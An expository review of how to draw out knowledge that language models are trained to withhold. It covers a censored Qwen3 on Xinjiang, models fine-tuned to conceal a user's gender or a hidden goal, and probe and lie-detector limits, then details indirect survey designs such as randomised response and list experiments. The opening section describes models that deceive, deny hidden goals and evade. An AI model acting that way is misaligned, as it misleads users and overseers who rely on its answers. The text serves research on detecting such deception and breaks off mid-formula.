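# Eliciting what a language model knows when it has been trained to evade certain topics

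## What it means for a model to know something it will not say

A large language model learns from very large collections of text to predict what comes next, and its developer then trains it further to answer questions as an assistant. This further training can also teach it to avoid certain topics. Some models refuse questions on those topics, change the subject or give false answers, even though they hold the relevant facts. Survey researchers have long faced the same difficulty with people, and have developed indirect questioning designs in which respondents never openly state the sensitive answer. Judging whether these designs could work on language models, and how they compare with more direct methods, first requires defining what it means for a model to know something.

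One example is Qwen3-32B, an open-weight model, which means that anyone can download its parameters, run it and inspect it. Chinese law requires its developer, the Chinese company Alibaba, to censor. In *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026) asked the model how policies in Xinjiang had affected Uyghur cultural traditions. It usually replies that the Chinese government has always protected and promoted those traditions, but occasionally it answers truthfully and mentions facts that an uncensored model also gives. Casademunt and colleagues conclude that Qwen3 has the knowledge and that its training suppresses it.

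Evasion here means any trained response that withholds what the model knows. The model can refuse to answer, deflect to another subject, or answer but omit the facts that matter. It can also assert something false or give an official-line answer, which is fluent and cooperative in tone but repeats an approved account in place of the established facts. Refusals are the easiest to count but can be a small share of evasive responses. On 90 questions about censored topics, Casademunt and colleagues found that Qwen3-32B refused about 6% of the time, while 37% of its responses contradicted at least one established fact. An auditor who counted only refusals would have missed most of the evasion on these questions. The questions were chosen because they tend to draw falsehoods, so the proportions do not carry over to censored topics in general.

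A model can evade a question without lying, for example by giving an official-line answer made up entirely of true but carefully selected statements. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025), which tests whether models contradict their own beliefs under pressure, counts only explicit falsehoods as lies and records evasive answers separately.

### Training, sampling and access

A model learns most of its facts in pretraining, its initial training on large collections of text. Post-training then shapes how the model answers and produces a fairly consistent assistant character, but the model can still imitate other characters. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) points out that the same model can speak as a climate scientist or as a conspiracy theorist who calls climate change a hoax. The model receives conversations in a chat template,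 whose special markers show where the user's turn ends and the assistant's begins. Training that shapes the assistant's turn may have less effect on text outside the template, so testers sometimes remove the template.

At each step the model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word), and a sampling program picks one according to a temperature setting. At temperature 0 the program always picks the most probable token. At temperature 1 it picks each token with the probability the model assigned, so the same question can get the official line one time and the truth another. If a model states a fact in a fraction p of its answers, the chance of seeing it at least once in n independent draws is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. When p is 2%, that chance is about 18% for ten draws and about 87% for a hundred.

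As a model processes text, each of its layers computes long lists of numbers called activations. A probe is a simple classifier, often a logistic regression, that researchers train on activations to predict some property, such as whether a statement is true. In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) call a method black-box if it uses only a model's input and output tokens. This includes methods where the tester begins a reply and the model finishes it. White-box methods need the model's internal states. Outside auditors of unreleased commercial models usually get only black-box access, whereas open-weight models allow both kinds of method.

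### Absent, suppressed or falsely believed

A model may give the official line on Xinjiang every time because it lacks the true account, either because the training text omitted it or because the model was too small to retain it. The model may instead have the true account but suppress it. Suppressed knowledge here means a fact that the model can state under some conditions but has been trained not to state when someone asks normally. Or the model may have absorbed the official account as true, in which case it holds a false belief and withholds nothing. Only suppression counts as evasion. In the terms Ren and colleagues use, a model with a false belief is inaccurate but honest.

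A model that gives a false answer on a censored topic may believe it. In *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models* (*Nature*, 2026), Waight, Yang and colleagues found that 3.1 million Chinese-language documents in CulturaX, an open training corpus, matched text that the Chinese state had scripted or curated. That is 1.64% of the corpus's Chinese documents, and about 41 times the rate for Chinese Wikipedia. They then gave Llama-2-13b, an American open-weight model, additional pretraining on such material. After as few as 6,400 documents, its answers to Chinese-language prompts about Chinese politics were more favourable to the government than the original model's in nearly 80% of comparisons. Because the study measured only how favourable the answers were, it does not show that the model held any particular false proposition to be true, but it does show that a pro-government answer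 can come from pretraining data without any training to conceal.

The wording of an answer cannot show whether the model is hiding something. *Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates this with two models that both deny having the same hidden goal. Only one of them was trained to have that goal, so its denial is a lie and the other model's is true.

A model can also fail to state a fact it has encoded because it cannot recall it. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David et al., 2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, with no censorship involved. It counts a fact as encoded if the model can supply it when shown the passage that originally led up to it. It counts the fact as known only if the model also answers four differently worded questions about it, two of which ask for the subject of the fact given its object. Frontier models such as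 GPT-5 and Gemini 3 encoded 95–98% of the facts, but without step-by-step reasoning they failed to recall 25–33%. Recall was worst for rare facts. So a model may have encoded an obscure detail about a protest and fail to produce it when asked, without suppressing it. A fair test of suppression would compare sensitive facts with harmless ones that are about as obscure.

### Working tests of knowledge

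*What Do Large Language Models Know?* (2025), a philosophical paper, observes that the literature has no clear account of what kind of knowledge these models acquire or when to attribute it to them. According to *Open Problems and a Hypothetical Path Forward in LLM Knowledge Paradigms* (2025), the most common definition is that a model knows a fact if it correctly answers the corresponding question. This definition doesn't work for models trained to evade questions, because it would count every successful evasion as ignorance. Researchers have turned to other tests.

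One test of whether a model knows something it will not say is whether it sometimes answers correctly, as Qwen3 does. This evidence is strongest for detailed open-ended questions, where a lucky guess is unlikely, whereas a model that answers yes/no questions at random will be right half the time. Pooling several answers makes the test more sensitive. A single response from Qwen3-32B mentioned 45% of the reference facts on average, but when Casademunt and colleagues pooled ten responses per question, the model had stated 69% of the facts more often than it contradicted them. An occasional correct answer doesn't show that the model has a settled view. It may have learned both the official account and the independent one, and reproduce whichever the sampling happens to start.

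Failing this test proves even less. In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) asked three small open-weight models about 1,700 ordinary factual questions, such as who wrote a certain book, and sampled 1,000 answers to each. For 9% of the questions, none of the sampled answers was correct, yet a probe on the model's activations ranked the true answer above every wrong one.

A second test is whether the model answers correctly when it has no incentive to evade. Ren and colleagues ask the model a neutral question three times, add two indirect questions if the proposition is a yes/no matter, and record "no belief" if the replies are inconsistent. Hollinsworth and colleagues define the test more formally, using the smallest change that removes the pressure to deny a statement from a context. If the model then affirms the statement with high probability, they count it as having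 believed the statement in the original context too.

This works well when the pressure comes from the prompt, but trained evasion is built into the weights and triggered by the topic itself, so the tester has nothing obvious to delete. The "default belief" that von Klinski and colleagues use has the same problem. They define it as whatever the ordinary assistant consistently says, over five samples at temperature 1, when it has no incentive to lie. Censorship training shapes that same assistant, so anyone who used its plain answers as the baseline would record the official line as the model's belief.

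Testers can instead drop the chat format or ask the model to speak as somebody else, but this may change the belief they meant to reveal. In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) told Google's Gemini in its instructions that it was Qwen, and found it very hard to convince the model otherwise. The model dropped other assigned roles as soon as they asked it to stop role-playing. They interpreted the Qwen case as a real change in what the model believed about itself. When a censored model is told to speak as an unbiased one, it could be dropping a pretence or adopting a new one, and testers cannot tell which from its answer alone.

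Another kind of evidence that a model knows a fact is that it uses the fact in another task. Cywiński and colleagues fine-tuned a model to give advice suited to a user of one particular gender while denying that it knew the user's gender. They then checked that it could answer new questions whose right answer depended on that gender. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, built a similar model. When translating a first-person English sentence into French, it chose the feminine forms "allée" and "contente" and reasoned explicitly that the user was female. When asked directly, the model said it had no information about the user's gender.

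The model's useful behaviour, or its denial, may be a reflex. Smith and colleagues give the example of a model fine-tuned to answer wrongly whenever the user is called Alice. The model need not represent the right answer and decide to withhold it. It may even have learned that the right answer is different when the user is called Alice. Cooney and colleagues surveyed seven families of open-weight models trained to conceal things and found limited evidence that most of them held the beliefs they were supposed to be lying about. Success on tasks far from the training examples makes a reflex less likely but does not rule it out.

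The remaining test looks for the fact inside the model. Gekhman and colleagues make this precise. Take a question, a set of correct answers and a set of plausible wrong ones, and let some function score every answer. The model's knowledge of the fact, relative to that function, is

K = (correct–incorrect pairs in which the correct answer scores higher) ÷ (all such pairs).

An external scoring function can use only the model's token probabilities, while an internal one can also use its activations. Knowledge is hidden when some internal function gives a clearly higher K, averaged over many facts, than any external function does. The relative gap averaged 40% across the three models, ranging from 14% for Llama to 57% for Gemma. None of this involved censorship, so a fact can be hidden in this sense without being suppressed. A probe can also track something other than truth. von Klinski and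 colleagues built a test in which the true answer violated a formatting instruction and the false answer followed it. Seven of eight earlier probes did worse than chance, apparently because they tracked whether an answer followed the instruction as much as whether it was true.

Researchers also argue that a model must know a widely known fact because the fact was surely in its pretraining text. This argument is persuasive for a famous event but weaker for details that a developer may have filtered out before training.

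Cooney and colleagues point to a circularity in all of this. Showing that a model believes something other than what it says already means detecting a lie, so every confirmed case is one where some method has worked. The definition of suppressed knowledge used here has the same limit, since it requires that the model can state the fact under some conditions. If no known method could bring out a fact, the model would appear not to know it.

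### What the four families of methods estimate

Indirect questioning estimates how common an answer is across many respondents. In its best-known form, the list experiment, each respondent reports only how many statements on a list they agree with, and a randomly chosen half see one extra, sensitive statement. The difference between the two groups' average counts estimates the share of respondents who agree with the extra statement. With a model, the respondents would have to be many separate samples or many versions of a prompt. The tester must already know which statement to test, and learns nothing about any single answer.

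Honesty elicitation changes the prompt, the sampling or the weights so that the model answers more truthfully. The result is a factual claim, which can cover things the tester had not thought to ask about. Someone then has to check the claim against another source, since a less evasive answer can still be wrong.

Probing estimates whether a model's activations encode a property, such as the truth of a statement, regardless of what the model outputs. Lie detection judges whether the model believes a particular answer is false, so a model that believes the official line should pass. It does not correct the answer or supply the missing fact. The two families overlap because some lie detectors are probes, though others work by asking the model a follow-up question.

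The four kinds of result cannot be converted into one another. For example, a list experiment might find that a model endorses a statement about restrictions on Uyghur-language schooling 30% of the time. The model might know the fact and reveal it in three samples out of ten, or it might have no settled view and agree with any statement about 30% of the time. Running the same experiment with equally plausible false statements would help distinguish these two cases.

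## How indirect survey designs work and what each assumes

*Randomized Response* (Warner, 1965) lists modesty, fear of seeming bigoted and simple reluctance to tell secrets to strangers as reasons people evade survey questions. Some of these people refuse to take part, while others knowingly give wrong answers.

People may not answer a survey question truthfully because they think the topic is nobody else's business, fear punishment if their answer reaches an employer or the police, or want the interviewer to think well of them. Tourangeau and Yan (2007) reviewed the research in *Sensitive questions in surveys* and found that misreporting is common and depends largely on the situation, including the survey's design. The same people might therefore answer more truthfully under a different design.

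Indirect designs make it hard to work out what any one person believes or has done, so respondents are unlikely to be punished or judged for their answers. This secrecy helps less with people who find the topic itself intrusive, because most of these designs still require them to read the sensitive item. It doesn't help with people who deceive themselves. It also means that researchers need more respondents.

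### Randomised response

In randomised response, a chance device partly determines each answer. Suppose researchers want to know what share π of a population has shoplifted. They give each respondent a spinner that lands on "I have shoplifted" with probability p and on "I have never shoplifted" with probability 1 − p. The respondent spins it where the interviewer can't see it and answers only "yes" or "no" to the statement it landed on.

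A "yes" can come from a shoplifter whose spinner landed on the first statement, or from an honest shopper whose spinner landed on the other one. The expected share of "yes" answers, λ, is therefore

λ = pπ + (1 − p)(1 − π) = (2p − 1)π + 1 − p.

Solving for π gives Warner's estimator:

π = (λ + p − 1) ÷ (2p − 1).

If p is 0.7 and 42% of people say "yes", the estimate is (0.42 + 0.7 − 1) ÷ 0.4 = 0.30.

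In this example, half of the people who say "yes" have shoplifted, as have about 16% of those who say "no". An interviewer who hears "yes" can therefore raise the estimated probability that the person has shoplifted from 30% to only 50%.

The spinner also adds noise. With n respondents, the variance of the estimate is

λ(1 − λ) ÷ [n(2p − 1)²] = π(1 − π) ÷ n + p(1 − p) ÷ [n(2p − 1)²].

The term π(1 − π) ÷ n is the sampling variance that a direct question would also have if everyone answered truthfully. The spinner adds the rest. For 1,000 people in the example, the two parts are 0.00021 and 0.00131, so the spinner accounts for 86% of the variance. The standard error is about 0.039, compared with 0.014 for a direct question answered truthfully.

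Researchers can trade privacy against precision by changing p. At p = 1, the spinner always lands on the same statement, so the question is effectively direct. At p = 0.5, half of all answers are "yes" whatever the truth, so the survey yields no information. In Warner's intermediate example, where π is 0.5 and p is 0.75, a standard error of 0.05 requires about 400 respondents, compared with about 100 for a direct question.

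The extra noise may be worth accepting if enough people would lie when asked directly. Warner compared the methods by mean squared error, which is the variance plus the square of the bias. In one of his cases, 60% of the population belongs to the sensitive group and a tenth of that group denies it, so direct questions understate the share by six percentage points. With 1,000 respondents and p = 0.7, the mean squared error of randomised response is 40% of that of direct questions. With p = 0.6, it is 162%. Doubling the sample lowers that figure to 84%, because a larger sample reduces the variance but not the bias.

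The spinner does not always do better than the direct question when people lie, though. If the true share is 50% and both groups lie equally often, the lies cancel out and the direct question does better. All these comparisons also assume that everyone answers truthfully when using the spinner, which Warner left to be tested by experiment.

Randomized response assumes that people understand the procedure, trust it and follow it. Blair and Imai (2012), in *Statistical Analysis of List Experiments*, point out that many respondents find it hard to see how chance protects them, and that researchers can't easily check whether someone used an unsupervised device correctly. If the true share is π and a fraction r of respondents ignore the spinner and answer "yes" or "no" with equal probability, the expected estimate is (1 − r)π + r/2. With r at 10%, a true share of 30% is estimated as 32%, which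 is a small error, but a true share of 2% is estimated as 6.8%, more than three times the true value.

A common variant, forced response, uses a die. EGAP's *10 Things to Know About Survey Experiments*, a guide from a network of political scientists, describes a survey in Nigeria that asked people whether they had known any militants. Respondents were to say "no" if they rolled a 1, "yes" if they rolled a 6, and answer truthfully on any other roll. If π is the share of people who had known militants, the expected share of "yes" answers is 1/6 + (2/3)π. The design assumes that people who had not known any militants will still say "yes" when they roll a 6, but some may be unwilling to.

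Another variant replaces the opposite statement with an unrelated one, such as "I was born in April". If p is again 0.7 and one person in twelve was born in April, the standard error for 1,000 people falls from 0.039 to 0.019. But about 93% of the people who say "yes" now have the sensitive trait, so the design gives them little privacy.

### The crosswise model

Yu, Tian and Tang (2008), in *Two new models for survey sampling with sensitive characteristic*, objected that both of Warner's statements are sensitive, that the method needs a device, and that researchers had used it almost only in face-to-face interviews. Their crosswise model replaces the spinner with a harmless fact about the respondent.

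The researchers pair the sensitive statement with one whose frequency they already know, such as "My mother was born in January or February", which is true of roughly one person in six. The respondent works out a private answer to each statement and reports only whether the two answers are the same or different. "Same" means either two yeses or two noes, so its expected share is

λ = pπ + (1 − p)(1 − π),

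where p is now the frequency of the harmless fact. This is Warner's equation again, and the same estimator and variance follow from it. If 63.3% of respondents report "same" and p is 1/6, the estimate is (0.633 + 0.167 − 1) ÷ (0.333 − 1) = 0.30.

The choice of harmless fact strongly affects the standard error. With p = 1/6 and 1,000 people, the standard error is about 0.023. Yu and colleagues illustrate their model with births between August and December, where p is about 5/12. Because this is close to one half, the standard error with the same number of people would be about 0.095, which is too large for most purposes.

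This design alone assumes that the harmless fact is statistically independent of the sensitive trait. A spinner guarantees independence, but a birthday or house number only makes it plausible. Researchers must also have the right value of p for the people they surveyed, and respondents must know the harmless fact about themselves. Random answers pull the estimate towards 50%, as in Warner's design.

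Respondents in the crosswise model still have to read the sensitive statement and decide whether it is true of them, so Yu and colleagues overstate the model's advantage when they say that respondents do not face any sensitive question. A better argument for the model is that neither answer proves innocence. Jann, Jerke and Krumpal chose to test it for a similar reason in *Asking Sensitive Questions Using the Crosswise Model*, because it seemed well suited to overcoming the self-protective "no" that people give when it looks safe whatever the truth.

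Yu and colleagues' other proposal, the triangular model, does have a safe answer. Respondents tick a circle if neither statement is true of them and a triangle otherwise, so a truthful circle means they do not have the sensitive trait. The model is somewhat more precise than the crosswise model, with a standard error of 0.019 in the example, but anyone who wants to hide the trait can tick the circle. The crosswise answers also differ in how strongly they suggest the trait. When π is 0.30 and p is 1/6, about 68% of people who report "different" have it, compared with 8% of those who report "same". A respondent who worked this out might prefer to say "same".

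### List experiments

A list experiment hides the sensitive answer inside a total. Blair and Imai trace the idea to a 1979 proposal by Raghavarao and Federer. It is also known as the item count technique, for which they cite Miller's 1984 work. Political scientists first used it in the 1991 National Race and Politics Survey in the United States. Interviewers read respondents a list of things that might make people angry, such as a higher petrol tax, and asked how many upset them, but not which ones. A randomly chosen group heard one more item, about a black family moving in next door.

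Let Y₀ be the number of harmless items a person would affirm, and let Z be 1 if the sensitive item is true of that person and 0 otherwise. People who see the short list report Y₀, and people who see the long list report Y₀ + Z. Random assignment makes the average of Y₀ the same in both groups, apart from chance, so it drops out when researchers subtract one group's average from the other's:

average count with the sensitive item − average count without it = average of Z = π.

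Suppose 500 people see four harmless items and affirm 2.10 on average, while another 500 see the same four plus the sensitive one and affirm 2.40. The estimate is the difference, 0.30. If the counts have a standard deviation of 1 in each group, the estimate's standard error is √(1/500 + 1/500), or about 0.063.

The list is less precise than the other designs because only half the sample sees the sensitive item and people's differing views on the harmless items add noise. The table compares the designs for 1,000 people and a true share of 30%, assuming everyone answers honestly under every indirect design. The last column shows how many people with the trait would have to deny it under direct questioning for the indirect design to have the smaller mean squared error.

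| Design | Standard error | 95% range | People needed to match 1,000 truthful direct answers | Denial rate at which it beats asking directly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct question, answered truthfully | 0.014 | 27–33% | 1,000 | – |
| Crosswise, p = 1/6 | 0.023 | 26–34% | about 2,500 | about 6% |
| Warner's spinner, p = 0.7 | 0.039 | 22–38% | about 7,250 | about 12% |
| List, 500 people per group | 0.063 | 18–42% | about 19,000 | about 21% |

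The loss of precision was just as clear in the 1991 survey. Blair and Imai put the standard error for the item about a black family at 0.050, compared with 0.007 for a direct question with the same sample size. The list estimate was 6.8%, which is too imprecise to distinguish from zero.

Researchers can recover some of the precision with a double list, in which every respondent sees two different lists and the sensitive item appears on only one of them, chosen at random. Each person then contributes to both sides of the comparison, and if the two counts are uncorrelated, the standard error in the example falls from 0.063 to 0.045. Researchers can also choose harmless items that few people would affirm together, so that most counts fall near the middle. But if the counts vary too little, they can reveal individual answers. If everyone were known to affirm exactly two harmless items, a count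 of three would show that the respondent had also affirmed the sensitive one.

Researchers also use lists to measure evasion, by subtracting the list estimate from the share who affirm the item when asked directly. Blair and Imai did this for a 1994 survey item about anger at black leaders asking for affirmative action. White respondents without a college education hid their anger more than graduates did, by 44.5 to 51.5 percentage points depending on party. But Blair and Imai warn that the same pattern could arise if some graduates also lied about their counts. The gap is also imprecise because the list estimate is. With 1,000 people in the list experiment and another 1,000 asked directly, a gap of less than about 13 points could easily be chance.

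### How a list experiment can fail

Subtracting the averages works only if respondents count the sensitive item truthfully and if adding it doesn't change their total for the harmless items. That total need not be truthful.

A design effect occurs when adding the sensitive item changes answers to the harmless ones. People may judge items relative to one another, so a petrol tax seems less upsetting next to something worse. Or they may report a lower count to distance themselves from the list. Blair and Imai recommend choosing unambiguous harmless items on which people already have firm opinions.

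They also devised a test for design effects. Someone who affirms y harmless items can only report y or y + 1 on the long list, depending on the sensitive item. It follows that, for each y,

share who affirm y harmless items and the sensitive one = P(count ≤ y on the short list) − P(count ≤ y on the long list),

share who affirm y harmless items but not the sensitive one = P(count ≤ y on the long list) − P(count ≤ y − 1 on the short list).

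These are shares of people, so none of them can be negative. If an estimate is negative by more than chance would explain, the sensitive item must have changed the other answers. The test checks the two sets of shares separately and rejects the assumption of no design effect if the smaller p-value is below 0.025. This threshold is half the usual 0.05 because there are two tests.

In the 1991 survey, 8 of the 589 people with the short list (1.36%) said that nothing on it upset them. Among those whose list also included the item about the black family, 19 of 624 (3.04%) said so. Adding an item can't lower anyone's count if they answer truthfully, but the estimated share of people upset by that item alone was −1.7%. The smaller p-value was 0.022, so Blair and Imai rejected the assumption. When the added item was about affirmative action instead, the smaller p-value was 0.394, and they did not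 reject it.

Passing the test is weak evidence that a list is sound. Upward and downward design effects can cancel out, and lies about the sensitive item can mask a design effect. In Blair and Imai's simulations, the test had little power when about half of respondents would affirm the sensitive item. In some conditions it had no power, even with a larger sample.

Even without a design effect, the count can reveal a respondent's answer to the sensitive item. Someone who affirms every item on the long list has admitted the sensitive one, and a ceiling effect occurs when such people report one item fewer to avoid this. A floor effect occurs when hardly anybody would affirm the harmless items. A person to whom only the sensitive item applies may then report zero instead of one, because the interviewer could guess which item it was. Both effects lower the estimate. A count of zero also reveals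 that the person rejects the sensitive item, which matters if that is the embarrassing answer.

The 1991 lists were vulnerable to a ceiling effect, because nearly 40% of the people with the short list affirmed all three items. Blair and Imai derive limits on the true share that hold however many people lied in these ways. For the affirmative action item, the ordinary estimate of 49.5% is the lower limit, and their formula gives an upper limit of about 66%, before allowing for sampling error. They also fitted a model that estimated the floor liars at about 1.2% of the population and the ceiling liars at close to zero. These estimates are reassuring only if, as the model assumes, people's answers to the sensitive item are unrelated to their harmless counts once age, sex, education and region are taken into account.

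Some people miscount or don't pay attention. An and Liu (2020), in *Eliciting Information from Sensitive Survey Questions*, consider the case where a fraction r of each group picks a count at random. With J harmless items, random counts average J/2 on the short list and (J + 1)/2 on the long one, a difference of one half. The expected estimate is therefore (1 − r)π + r/2, the same as with a spinner. If the longer list produces more careless answers, the estimate can be too high or too low.

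An and Liu built a broader test that allows for such carelessness and applied it to list experiments from five recently published articles. The assumptions failed in most cases. Five articles are not a representative sample, and a failed test does not show whether the cause was misreporting, faulty random assignment or a design effect. Still, the researchers who used these lists had relied on the assumptions without checking them.

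The extra item makes one list longer, which may also change the count regardless of the item's content. EGAP mentions placebo-controlled lists as one of the newer designs. These add a placebo item to the short list, with a true answer researchers already know, such as something nobody could have done. Both groups then see the same number of items, and the placebo should add nothing to the count.

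### Endorsement experiments

In an endorsement experiment, researchers ask people how much they support an ordinary policy, and tell a random group of them that a controversial person or organisation has endorsed it. They never ask about the sensitive subject itself. If support differs between that group and the rest, the researchers attribute the difference to people's feelings about the endorser.

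Imai, Bullock and Shapiro (2011), in *Statistical Analysis of Endorsement Experiments*, used an endorsement experiment to study support for militant groups among 6,000 people in Pakistan. One question described a World Health Organization plan for universal polio vaccination and asked respondents to rate it on a five-point scale. Some respondents were also told that Al-Qaida supported the plan. The survey used three other policies and three other militant groups in the same way. More than 90% of people responded.

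To combine the four policies, Imai and colleagues used a model from educational testing. In its simplest form, a person i supports policy j, endorsed by group k, when

αⱼ + βⱼ(xᵢ + sᵢⱼₖ) > random error.

Here xᵢ is the person's general position on policies of this kind, and sᵢⱼₖ is the shift that the endorsement causes. The constant αⱼ reflects how popular the policy is, and βⱼ reflects how strongly support for it depends on xᵢ. The model estimates the average shift for each group, measured in standard deviations of people's positions. These averages show whether people like one group more than another, or like a group more in one region than in another, but not what share of people support a group.

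The assumption specific to endorsement experiments is that an endorsement affects ratings of a policy only through feelings about the endorser. But people may also infer something about the policy itself. Someone who hears that Al-Qaida backs a reform of religious schools could conclude that the reform is more radical than it sounds, and so oppose it. The policies must also belong to a single dimension of opinion, and respondents must not already have strong views on them, or an endorsement would barely change their ratings.

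The results can depend heavily on the statistical model. Imai and colleagues compared estimated support for each militant group with the number of violent incidents in each part of Pakistan. Their model gave correlations between −0.41 and −0.59, while a standard model fitted to the same survey gave −0.37 to 0.02. We can't tell from the survey alone which correlations are closer to the truth.

### Third-person questions

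The simplest indirect method is to ask respondents to evaluate other people's habits rather than their own, which the survey software company Qualtrics mentions in *Two More Tips for Asking Sensitive Survey Questions*. Researchers might ask, for example, how many out of a hundred people in the respondent's line of work have taken a bribe, then average the guesses. Respondents admit nothing about themselves and don't have to use a randomizing device or count items on a list.

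Researchers can interpret the average guess in two ways, and each requires its own assumption. If they treat respondents as informants, they must assume that respondents know how others behave, even though others may hide that behavior from them too. If they treat each guess as an indirect report of the respondent's own behavior, they must assume that people project their own behavior onto others.

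Suppose people who have taken bribes guess on average that a share a of others have done so, and everyone else guesses b. The average guess is then

πa + (1 − π)b.

With π at 0.30, a at 0.50 and b at 0.20, the average is 0.29, which happens to be close to π. If b is 0.05 instead, the average is about 0.19. Warner's equation has the same form, with p in place of a and 1 − p in place of b. But Warner's researchers know p because they set it when they build the spinner, whereas a and b are unknown here, and adding respondents would not reveal them.

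## Tests of indirect designs on people

Researchers rarely know the true answer to a sensitive question, so most tests of an indirect design compare its estimate with the one from a direct question. They count the design as better if it gives a higher estimate for a trait people would want to hide. Tourangeau and Yan call this the "more is better" assumption. A few studies avoid it by using official records, or by asking about things that are true of everybody or nobody.

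### The Mississippi referendum

In November 2011, 57.6% of Mississippi voters rejected an amendment to the state constitution declaring that life begins at conception. A telephone poll the day before had found that only 44% of likely voters planned to oppose it. The poll was further off on this amendment than on anything else on the ballot.

In *An Empirical Validation Study of Popular Survey Methodologies for Sensitive Questions*, Rosenfeld, Imai and Shapiro used this referendum to test three indirect designs. They interviewed 2,655 people listed in state records as having voted, all living in 19 counties where the amendment had done worse than the Republican vote for governor would suggest, so voters there seemed especially likely to hide a "no" vote. The official count in these counties was 65.3% against.

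When interviewers asked directly, 45.4% of people said they had voted "yes", 30.5% said "no", and 19.4% said they didn't know or refused to answer. Among those who reported a vote, about 40% said "no", which is 25 points too low.

In the list experiment, the short list had four harmless items, such as paying union dues and discussing politics with family. The long list added having voted "yes". People affirmed an average of 1.54 items on the short list and 2.11 on the long one, which implies that 56% voted "yes" and 44% "no". The 95% interval for "no" was 31% to 57%.

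In the randomised response design, people tossed a coin in private and said "yes" if it landed heads or if they had voted "yes". Half of the "no" voters would therefore say "yes", so the true share of "no" votes should be twice the share of "no" answers. Of those who answered, 31.5% said "no", which gives an estimate of 63% for the "no" vote.

In the endorsement experiment, interviewers asked people to rate the governor, Phil Bryant, and told a random group that he had campaigned for the amendment. That information lowered his average rating by 0.11 on a five-point scale. A statistical model converted that drop into an estimate of the share of people who opposed the amendment.

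The table shows how far each method's estimate was from the official "no" vote, averaged over the 19 counties. These are Rosenfeld and colleagues' weighted estimates from statistical models, so the list is somewhat more accurate here than in the simple subtraction above.

| Method | Average error (points) | Root-mean-square error (points) | Gave no answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct question | −23.6 | 24.2 | 19.4% |
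| List experiment | −14.9 | 16.8 | about 2% |
| Endorsement experiment | +6.9 | 11.8 | under 0.5% |
| Randomised response | +4.0 | 7.5 | 13.3% |

All three indirect designs did better than the direct question. Randomised response came closest, although many people seem not to have followed its instructions. The interviewers began with a practice question about whether people had voted. Everybody had, so everybody should have said "yes" however the coin landed, but about 8% said "no". Of those who later reported the result of the practice toss, 65% said heads. Assuming that some people said "heads" without tossing the coin, Rosenfeld and colleagues recalculated the "no" vote as 54.9%, about ten points below the official count.

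Confusion may even have improved the method's estimate in this case. The estimate is twice the share of "no" answers, so each percentage point of mistaken "no" answers adds two points to it. Rosenfeld and colleagues checked for this and found that counties with more mistaken answers to the practice question did not have higher referendum estimates.

The endorsement result depends heavily on the model. A simpler model that ignored differences between counties gave a median estimate of 51.6% in samples of 940 people, nearly 14 points too low. The county model's estimate was 7 points too high. The list experiment failed Blair and Imai's test for design effects (p = 0.003), and neither ceiling nor floor effects could explain the failure.

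Only about 5% of the people the survey firm tried to reach took part, and they may have voted differently from the rest. That would affect every method, so the ranking of the methods is more reliable than the estimates of their errors. The ranking also comes from only one referendum in one state, in counties the researchers chose because they expected a large bias.

### How large the bias usually is

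*When to Worry about Sensitivity Bias* (Blair, Coppock and Moor, 2020) collected published and unpublished list experiments from 1984 to 2017 and compared their estimates with those from direct questions. The estimates usually differed by less than 10 percentage points, and on some topics hardly at all.

The *Errata* to the article give corrected averages. When asked directly, people under-reported vote buying by 8.4 points and, across 21 studies, over-reported support for authoritarian governments by 14.2 points. Contrary to expectation, estimates of racial prejudice from direct questions were 3.8 points higher than those from lists, but the interval included zero. The average gap was 3.5 points across all the traits that researchers expected people to hide.

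Blair and colleagues argue that people misreport only when four conditions hold. They must have in mind someone, possibly themselves, who might judge or punish them. They must also believe that this person could work out their answer, that the person prefers a particular answer, and that they would suffer in some way for not giving it. A question can therefore be sensitive in one group but not in another.

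A list has the smaller mean squared error only if the bias it removes outweighs the noise it adds.

With N people split evenly between the two lists, Blair, Coppock and Moor, in *Supplementary Materials for When to Worry About Sensitivity Bias*, give the variance of the list estimate as

[π(1 − π) + 4 Var(Y₀) + 4 Cov(Y₀, Z)] ÷ (N − 1),

where Y₀ is again a person's count of harmless items and Z their true answer to the sensitive one. Most of the noise comes from the middle term. Under typical conditions the list estimate has about 14 times the variance of a direct one.

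A list is the better choice only if the direct question is off by more than 5.6 points with 1,000 people, or 3.9 points with 2,000. By these figures, a list is better for studying vote buying, but for a trait with the average bias of 3.5 points, a direct question would be more accurate at either sample size.

This calculation assumes that the list removes all the bias, and the meta-analysis also uses lists to measure how much people hide. In Mississippi, the simple list estimate was only about 4 points above the direct one, while the true bias was 25 points. That referendum would have appeared in a meta-analysis as mild misreporting. The averages may therefore be too low for topics where people also hide the truth in their counts.

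The noise matters even more when researchers compare groups. Crépon, Elsayed and Gazeaud (2025), in *Unbiased and Accurate*, asked 8,385 people in Egypt whether they planned to migrate to Europe without official papers. Respondents answered a direct question and a double list, and wrote an answer on an unsigned slip that they mixed with others in a transparent bag. Among men, 8.7% admitted such plans when asked directly and 13.2% did so on the slips, while the estimate from the list was 15.3%.

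The slips and the list gave similar results for men, but the list's standard error was 3.4 times larger. Collecting written answers in a bag hides who gave them without adding noise. Some respondents had taken part in an employment programme. The slips showed that it had reduced men's plans to migrate by about 5 points, while the list showed no detectable effect (p = 0.66). Nobody knows the respondents' true plans, so the evidence that the slips are accurate depends on their agreement with the list. The survey team also lost about 9% of the slips.

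### Careless and confused answers

List estimates can also be too high. *List Experiment Design, Non-Strategic Respondent Error, and Item Count Technique Estimators* (Ahlquist, 2018) describes an American survey whose placebo item was having been abducted by aliens. Of the 1,528 people whose list included it, 2.4% claimed all five experiences listed: being abducted, serving on a jury, facing a tax audit, having a flight cancelled and receiving telemarketing calls. The tax authority audits only about 1% of taxpayers a year, so most of these answers must have been mistakes.

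A similar share of people, up to 3.3%, claimed everything on lists about voter impersonation and about texting while driving. If a fraction r of people always choose the largest number on offer, the expected estimate is

(1 − r)π + r,

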